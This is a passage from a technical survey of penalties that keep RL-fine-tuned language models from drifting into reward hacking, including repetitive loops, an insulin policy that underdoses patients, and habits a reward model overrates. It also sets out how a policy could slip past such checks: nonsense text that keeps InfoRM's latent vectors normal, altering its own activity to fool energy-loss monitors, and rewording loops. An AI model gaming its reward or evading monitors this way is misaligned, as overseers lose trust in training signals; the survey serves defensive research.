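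Some recent work on training stability favours milder penalties. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that probability ratios exaggerate changes to rare tokens. Raising a token's probability from 0.001% to 0.1% multiplies it by 100 but adds only about 0.1 percentage points, while lowering another's from 99% to 80% removes 19 points. Yet the chi-squared term for the first token is nearly three times that for the second. Yao and colleagues instead penalise the squared difference in probability, weighted by how much better or worse than average the response scored. Before that weighting, the first token's term is about 37,000 times smaller than the second's.

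Some methods measure distance from the policy that generated the samples and penalize rare tokens less, because these are often exploratory. A loop or a hack can also begin with a rare token, so the milder penalty would be a poor choice for containment. A training run could use one measure to keep updates stable and another to limit the policy's distance from the original model.

### Comparing where two policies end up

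Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the situations that policies reach as well as the actions they take. An occupancy measure gives the share of time a policy spends in each state s while taking each action a, with later steps counting for less:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ_t γᵗ · 1(s_t = s, a_t = a) ]

The discount γ is between 0 and 1. The last factor is 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise.

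One test environment simulates a policy giving insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less than the reference policy would in the same state. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Comparing actions only measures how the policy's doses differ from what the reference would give a patient whose glucose is already this high, while comparing occupancy measures also accounts for how often the reference's patients reach that level.

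The same difference applies to the loop of Bs. The per-token KL after 99 Bs is tiny, but the reference model would write 99 Bs in a row only about once in 9,400 tries.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r above zero on the states and actions of the reference policy. For any policy that stays within the states and actions the reference sometimes visits, they prove that

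true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ρ) ) )

The gains in proxy and true reward are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Suppose the correlation between the two rewards is 0.8, the chi-squared divergence is 1 and the proxy reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations. The true reward must then have risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the theorem's lower bound is negative, it doesn't rule out a loss of true reward. Penalising differences between actions provably can't give this kind of guarantee in general, for almost any form of the penalty.

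They tested the idea in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy reward is average speed, and an unregularised policy raises it by blocking motorway on-ramps. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions. In a small grid world, a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The other two environments are the glucose simulator and a chat model trained on human preferences. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

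| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL between actions | Chi-squared between occupancy measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The glucose results support the explanation about drift. Penalizing KL between actions prevented a disastrous result, but the policy ended up no better than the reference. Replacing KL with chi-squared didn't help (−74.8), but keeping KL and applying it to occupancy measures instead of actions was enough to improve on the reference (−48.9). In the tomato world, the choice of divergence mattered as well as what the penalty compared.

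The researchers chose each penalty strength using the true reward, which real developers can't do. However, they report that occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths. For the chat model, they treated each response as a single action, which makes the two kinds of penalty identical, so they compared only the divergences. Chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, against 16.37 for the reference model. The 0.13 gap between chi-squared and KL is smaller than the spread between the KL runs, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared works better in language models.

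### Why occupancy is hard to measure in text

A state must include everything that affects what happens next, which for a language model is the whole prefix. Li and colleagues define the corresponding distribution over prefixes. By the chain rule, comparing whole prefixes adds nothing beyond sequence KL.

An occupancy measure becomes useful when it describes the text with a few features, such as topic, tone or the share of repeated lines. For example, the drifting policy described earlier writes B 56% of the time, while the reference writes it at a fixed rate of 39%. After 1,000 tokens, the share of Bs is enough to detect the drift, because 56% is about 11 standard deviations above the reference's expected share.

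This comparison gives the same 60 nats as adding up the per-token terms. Summarising text with features can never increase the KL, so the KL between occupancy measures can't exceed the sequence KL. But features can ignore harmless differences in wording. Developers could then set a strict limit on tone or repetition without preventing the many small changes that make up useful learning.

Anyone using the divergence would also have to estimate it, because nobody can calculate how often a language model reaches a given tone or topic. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the trained policy's states from the reference policy's. Its output d estimates the logarithm of the probability ratio between the two policies, and they subtract an amount proportional to exp(d) from the reward.

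Estimating the distance with a discriminator is difficult for the rare states that matter most. A sample of 1,000 responses from the reference will probably contain none with a long loop, so a discriminator trained on it can't distinguish a looping rate of one in ten thousand from one in a billion. Long texts also differ in many small ways, and the discriminator might rely on harmless differences in wording to separate the policy's texts from the reference's. Fixed features avoid that problem, but then the penalty misses any drift the features don't measure.

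Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy measures to matter more as language models hold longer conversations and use tools. An agent's states also include things outside the text, such as which files it has changed. It would be much easier to estimate how often the reference policy edits the tests it has to pass than to measure tone.

### Distances between tokens

KL and the other divergences described so far treat all tokens as equally different. An embedding represents a token as a list of numbers, and training usually places tokens with similar uses near each other. The Wasserstein distance uses this geometry. It is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into another, where moving probability from token i to token j costs the distance c(i, j) between them:

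W(π, ρ) = min over P of Σ P(i, j) · c(i, j)

P(i, j) is the amount moved from i to j, and the amounts must add up to the two distributions.

Suppose the reference gives "cat" a probability of 90% and "kitten" and "table" 5% each. One policy swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "kitten", and another swaps those of "cat" and "table". Both policies have a KL divergence of 2.5 nats from the reference. If the distance from "cat" is 0.2 to "kitten" and 1 to "table", the Wasserstein distance from the reference is 0.17 for the first policy and 0.85 for the second.

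*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na et al., 2026) replaces KL with the Wasserstein distance. Calculating this distance exactly for a full vocabulary is too slow, so the method uses a smoothed version, the Sinkhorn distance, which a short iterative procedure can approximate. The procedure also yields a penalty for each token, which the method subtracts from the reward. In dialogue tests with Gemma-2B, the method won more comparisons than KL and several other divergences.

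The objective still sums distances between the two models' next-token distributions, on prefixes sampled from the policy. When both models predict the next token of a loop, almost no probability has to be moved, so the penalty for continuing the loop is close to zero, as it is with KL.

This distance can also weaken the penalty for entering the loop. Without smoothing, it never exceeds the largest distance between any two tokens, however unlikely the policy's choice is under the reference. If all tokens are one unit apart, it equals total variation. In the two-token example with A and B one unit apart, the first B would add 0.99 to the penalty, and the whole loop would add 7.4. If the embedding placed A and B 0.1 apart, the whole loop would add 0.74.

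Na and colleagues tried to measure meaning better, and their results suggest that this improves ordinary dialogue. To contain reward hacking, the distance would have to cover whole responses, which would require a way to embed a response and a sample of the reference model's own responses to compare it with.

### Comparing whole responses

Two methods by overlapping teams come closer to this. The first is InfoRM, a 2024 reward model that Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extend in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. InfoRM compresses each response into a latent vector, a list of numbers from which it calculates the reward. Its training keeps information that helps predict human preferences and discards the rest.

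The 2025 paper adds a penalty based on these vectors. The researchers collect responses from the fine-tuned model and calculate the mean m and covariance matrix S of their latent vectors. A policy's response with latent vector h then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of

D² = (h − m)ᵀ · S⁻¹ · (h − m)

The IBL penalty lowers the reward as a response gets farther from the fine-tuned model's responses. The distance measures how unusual the response is, allowing for how much each direction normally varies and how the directions are correlated. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently far from the fine-tuned model's, while normal responses from the trained policies stayed close.

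The researchers also use this distance to monitor training. If the fine-tuned model's latent vectors follow a normal distribution, they can calculate how often a D² at least as large as a given response's would occur by chance. They flag the response if that frequency is below a threshold such as 1%, and they track the share of flagged responses during training. A rising share is a signal to stop or to strengthen the penalty.

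This method compares finished responses with responses that the fine-tuned model wrote on its own. Few of those contain loops, so a looping response should stand out if the latent vector represents repetition, even though the reference would have continued the loop. The vector may not represent it, because InfoRM discards information that doesn't help to predict preferences. If its training comparisons contain few loops, it may never learn to distinguish a short loop from a long one.

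The second method uses the policy's internal activity. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, define the energy of a vector inside the model as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The energy loss is the energy entering the final layer minus the energy leaving it, averaged over the tokens of the response. They found that it rises during reinforcement learning and rises most in responses that GPT-4 identified as hacks. Their reward is

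r(x, y) − w · | loss of fine-tuned model on x − loss of policy on x |

where w sets the strength of the penalty. They calculate the fine-tuned model's energy loss in advance for each prompt, so it doesn't depend on the policy's prefix. Averaging over tokens also does less harm here than with KL. If looping text has an unusual energy loss, a longer loop pulls the average further from normal, whereas it pulls average KL towards zero. The paper doesn't establish whether loops have this property.

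With Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 rated the new method better than PPO with a KL penalty in 59% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and worse in 11%, with the rest tied. The figures were 46% and 21% on harmlessness prompts, and 57% and 18% on Reddit summaries. The method also improved results when combined with InfoRM. GPT-4 judged overall quality in these comparisons and also identified the hacks, so an error it misses could affect both kinds of evidence.

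### Exploiting the embedding

The policy could also exploit any of these distances. A Wasserstein distance based on token embeddings is vulnerable because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings can be close together. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" could then reverse the meaning of an answer while adding little to the distance.

InfoRM calculates the reward from the latent vector, so a policy that keeps its vectors within the normal range can't reach the extreme rewards outside it. But the penalty depends on the same network as the reward, so nonsensical text that produces the latent vector of a good ordinary answer earns a good reward and a small penalty. The TOMPA attack found nonsense that other reward models scored very highly, and a similar search could look for nonsense that scores well and also has a small Mahalanobis distance. Using a separate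 network for the penalty would help, as long as the two networks didn't make the same mistakes.

Energy loss has a more basic weakness, because it depends on the policy's own final layer, which reinforcement learning changes. The policy could in principle keep writing the same hack and adjust its internal activity until the energy loss looked normal. InfoRM stays fixed during training, so the policy can influence its measurements only through the text it writes.

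## Changing the reference model or penalising repetition directly

Developers can keep the KL penalty but use a reference model that doesn't predict that a loop will continue. They can also subtract a repetition penalty from the reward, which works whatever the reference model predicts. Persona-preserving regularisation, described earlier, does neither, because it changes only the prompts on which the two models are compared.

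### References trained against repetition

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed repetition mainly on the standard training objective, which trains a model to predict the next token of human text but never to continue its own imperfect text. In greedy continuations from their transformer, 43% of short token sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

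Their remedy adds a loss that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. For a set C of such tokens, the unlikelihood loss is

L = − Σ log( 1 − p(c | prefix) )

where the sum runs over the tokens c in C. A token with a probability of 10% adds 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 99% adds 4.6. In the token-level version, C contains every token already in the text except the correct next one. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation, and the loss penalises each token that belongs to a repeated sequence.

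Xu and colleagues, who measured the self-reinforcement effect, designed DITTO to remove it. They repeat a training sentence until it fills the model's input, up to 1,536 tokens. If p_n is a token's probability in the nth repeat of the sentence, the loss for that token is

L = − log( 1 − | p_n − λ · p_{n−1} | )

Training treats p_{n−1} as a fixed number, so the loss is smallest when p_n equals λ · p_{n−1}. With λ at 0.5, a token's probability should halve with every copy. Half of the updates use ordinary text, which teaches the model that some repetition, such as repeating a person's name, is useful.

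The table shows their results with greedy decoding on Wikipedia text. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Repeated four-token sequences | Repeated sentences | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 14.5% | 0.34 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 7.4% | 0.57 |
| Token- and sequence-level unlikelihood | 7.6% | 0.05% | 0.48 |
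| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – |

Unlikelihood training at both levels produced the least repetition, but DITTO looks more useful for a KL penalty. When Xu and colleagues gave the trained models a sentence repeated many times, the unlikelihood models still gave each copy a higher probability than the last, while under DITTO the probability fell rapidly. A model can therefore generate few loops of its own and still assign high probability to a loop that a policy has started.

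This could matter a lot for the earlier example of a policy that writes only Bs. Suppose a new reference model gives the first B a 1% chance and halves that chance after each B, down to a minimum of one in a million.

| Reference | KL for 1st B | KL for 11th B | Total for 1,000 Bs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 4.6 | 0.09 | 11.4 |
| Independent 1% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4,605 |
| Halving | 4.6 | 11.5 | about 13,750 |

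With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy could write more than five million Bs against the adaptive reference but only three Bs against the halving one. If the policy were also initialised from the halving reference, it would have no copying habit to exploit, and the penalty would discourage it from learning one.

The same reference would penalise legitimate repetition. If every token's probability halves, the first repeat of a 30-token chorus adds 21 nats more than the original, so a 20-nat budget would rule out most songs. Xu and colleagues found a version of this problem when they tried a looser loss, which only required p_n to be no higher than λ · p_{n−1}. The model learned to give any repeated sentence almost no probability after a single copy, and MAUVE fell to 0.66.

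DITTO's effect also depends on the length of its training examples. With examples of only 150 tokens, the probability of repetition fell at first but gradually rose again as the test input grew longer. A reference model for reasoning models would probably need to be trained on examples as long as their responses. Because DITTO trains on exact copies, it may do little against a policy that rewords each repetition.

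Both methods worked less well when Lee and colleagues tried them on newer models. They had removed a quarter of each model's width to reduce the compute needed to run it, and then retrained it. Removing width makes loops more common. With top-p sampling, 7.3% of passages from the reduced Llama-3.1-8B looped. Unlikelihood training lowered this to 5.4% and DITTO to 5.3%. In the reduced Llama-2-13B, where only 1.1% of passages looped, both methods slightly raised the rate.

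The paper's own method, RePAIR, trains on pairs of continuations that split where a loop begins, raising the probability of the one that doesn't loop relative to the one that does. It lowered the rates to 2.2% and 0.5%. The paper also reports the probability of the next loop token, which determines the continuation KL, when sentences are repeated up to ten times. This probability rose quickly towards its ceiling after ordinary retraining, but stayed lower after RePAIR combined with a modified form of distillation.

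All three teams evaluated these models as text generators, and none used one as the reference in a KL penalty. One simple test would be to repeat the silent-teacher experiment with a DITTO-trained copy of Mixtral as the reference, which would also provide the control that experiment lacked.

### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose a reference that withholds probability when it can't tell what trusted people would do. Like the Bayesian imitator described earlier, it weighs many hypotheses about those people. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all heavier ones. For each possible action a after a history h, it then uses the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives:

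ν(a | h) = min over kept hypotheses of their probability for a

Write μ for the true distribution of the trusted people's actions. If μ is among the kept hypotheses, ν never gives an action a higher probability than μ does. The log-ratio of the policy to ν is then at least as large as its log-ratio to μ, so

KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ)

Any policy within a KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the trusted people. If they would never delete a user's files, ν gives deletion a probability of zero, and so does every policy with a finite KL divergence from ν. An ordinary imitator can't guarantee this, as the earlier example showed.

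When the kept hypotheses disagree, the probabilities in ν add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. For example, the earlier imitator puts 99% of its weight on a hypothesis that gives B a 1% chance and 1% on a hypothesis that always predicts B. With α at 0.5%, it keeps both. The lowest probability is 1% for B and zero for A, so the agent asks for help 99% of the time. It asks less often as the imitator learns more. In earlier work, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubed probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over infinite time, so the probability of asking must approach zero.

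The inequality holds only while μ stays among the kept hypotheses. The proof that μ probably stays assumes that trusted people wrote the text, but in reinforcement learning the policy writes the prefix. In the example, suppose the 1% hypothesis is true and the imitator treats the policy's Bs as evidence. Each of the first three Bs adds 4.6 nats. By then the true hypothesis has so little weight that the imitator drops it, and every further B adds nothing. The total is therefore limited to 13.8 nats, three times the ordinary imitator's limit. A smaller α would raise this limit but lead to more requests for help. Updating the weights only on text from trusted people would remove the limit, because every B would then add 4.6 nats.

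Cohen and colleagues know of no tractable way to build the pessimistic imitator, so they could not test it. One possible approximation is to train several models and use the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the models cover every plausible hypothesis.

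An ensemble also doesn't help when all its members make the same prediction. Even if the ensemble used the lowest median probability that Chen and Wang measured after 200 copies of a sentence, continuing the loop would add only 0.0025 nats per token to the KL divergence. Adding a DITTO-trained model might fix this for exact loops, because one member's low probability is enough to lower the ensemble's minimum.

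### References that follow the policy

Another group of methods updates the reference model during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) applies this to DPO and two related methods. It describes a soft update, which mixes a fraction of the policy's parameters into the reference at every step, and a hard update, which replaces the reference with the policy at regular intervals.

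The updates improved a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rates on Reddit summaries by 8.4% for DPO and by 14.3% and 15% for the other two methods. Models trained this way also lost less quality as they moved further from the starting model. At the same KL divergence, GPT-4 rated them higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness.

Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that their method relaxes the limit on distance from the original model, but argue that moving away isn't bad if the results improve. For DPO's soft update, they found the largest gains when the fraction was 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.6, the reference trails a steadily moving policy by less than two updates, so it restrains little except sudden changes. This may be safer with DPO than with reinforcement learning, because DPO's policy doesn't generate new responses to find higher-scoring ones.

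One reason to move the reference in reinforcement learning is to keep training from stalling. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that with a fixed reference, the KL term grows until it dominates the objective, and progress typically stops after a few hundred steps. ProRL, a 2025 method, keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimiser.

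Zhang and Ba use a moving average of the policy's parameters. On questions that require a search engine, this change alone raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. WARP, a 2024 sequence-level method that also uses a moving average, scored 10.6% in the same test. Zhang and Ba also found that full fine-tuning needed at least a small KL penalty to avoid collapse.

Their equations also show how such a reference follows drift. Consider one direction in parameter space. Let s be the distance the reward alone would move the policy per update, c the fraction of the gap between policy and reference that the penalty removes per update, and η the weight on the old average. Then

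gap ← (η − c) · gap + s

If s stays constant, the gap between the policy and the reference settles at s / (1 − η + c). With a fixed reference, η is 1, so the policy stops at a distance of s/c from where it started. With a moving reference, the gap also settles, but the policy and the reference keep moving together.

Suppose c is 0.01. After 10,000 updates, the policy with a fixed reference is 100 steps of size s from the start. With η at 0.99, the policy is about 5,000 steps from the start but only 50 steps from its reference. Zhang and Ba approximate KL as proportional to the square of the gap, so the monitored KL would be a quarter of the fixed-reference value, even though the policy has moved 50 times as far. The reward's push would not stay constant for that long in real training, but the calculation shows that a low, steady KL is no evidence against drift.

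Periodic resets can also make it easier to enter a loop. Suppose a policy raises its chance of starting a loop from 1% to 10%, then to 50%, then to 100%, and the reference is reset to the current policy after each stage. The KL for that token is 0.14 nats in the first stage, 0.51 in the second and 0.69 in the third. Measured against the original reference, the final KL would be 4.6 nats.

The experiments still show benefits, including the better summaries that Ackermann and colleagues got from resets. None of these studies tested whether a moving reference learns a repetitive loop that earns high reward. Developers who use a moving reference could also keep the original model and monitor the policy's KL from it, though most of a loop's length would add little to that KL.

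### A repetition penalty in the reward

A program that checks the finished response can detect a loop even if the reference model would have continued it. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MiroMind-M1*, used such a program to train models for mathematics without a KL penalty. The program measures the share of the response's tokens that fall inside a repeating loop. They subtracted this share from the reward before comparing responses to the same problem.

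If a 1,000-token response starts looping after 100 tokens, its penalty is 0.9. If the loop continues until the response reaches 10,000 tokens, the penalty rises to 0.99, whereas the average per-token KL would fall. Li and colleagues note that dropping the KL term lets a policy drift far from the original model, and they added the penalty partly to prevent collapse into a narrow set of outputs. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two competition mathematics tests was steadier during training with the penalty than without it.

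The comparison doesn't show whether the repetition penalty could replace a KL penalty, because neither run had a KL penalty. It also covers only mathematics, where a correct solution rarely needs to repeat itself. A table, a song or test data may need the same lines many times, and a fixed penalty would lower the reward for doing what the user asked. A policy can also avoid a detector of exact loops by changing a few words in each copy, as in the near-repeats that Chen and Wang got from a stricter sampler.

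### Penalties written during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write penalties during training. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the policy's responses with their reward-model scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to score highly and can add a penalty for one of them to a list. A smaller model checks every later response against the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled response triggers it any more.

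They tested the method, Dynalize, on counselling replies and short stories, using a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives scores on benchmarks that the policy was not trained on.

| Task and training | Best score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

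GLM 5.2 also judged the counselling benchmark, so its scores could have been biased towards policies trained to avoid the habits it had listed. But the gap was about as large when Kimi K3 was the judge (4.06 to 3.54).

Many of the habits repeat across responses instead of within one. Without the penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly all the stories came to contain the word "galactic". A KL penalty is weak against such habits because they require little divergence from the reference. If the reference began 1% of its replies with "Okay", a policy could do so 60% of the time with a KL of only 2.1 nats. Dynalize can find these patterns because it compares responses to different prompts.

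This method usually misses a habit that is still rare. Each check gives GLM 5.2 two responses to each of 16 prompts, and a new penalty requires evidence from at least two prompts. If the habit occurs independently across responses, one that appears in 10% of them would meet this requirement in 84% of checks, but one that appears in 1% would meet it in only 4%. A rare but serious hack could therefore go unpenalised for a long time.

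A policy can also move to a hack that isn't on the list. Baldo and colleagues retrained the counselling reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons that favoured responses without the listed habits. When they trained a new policy on the retrained model, the benchmark score again rose then fell while the reward kept climbing, and Dynalize found mostly different habits. They take this as a reason to keep updating the penalties during training. Each update comes after the policy has begun to use the hack. The study doesn't test whether a KL penalty against a frozen reference would slow the policy in finding the next hack.
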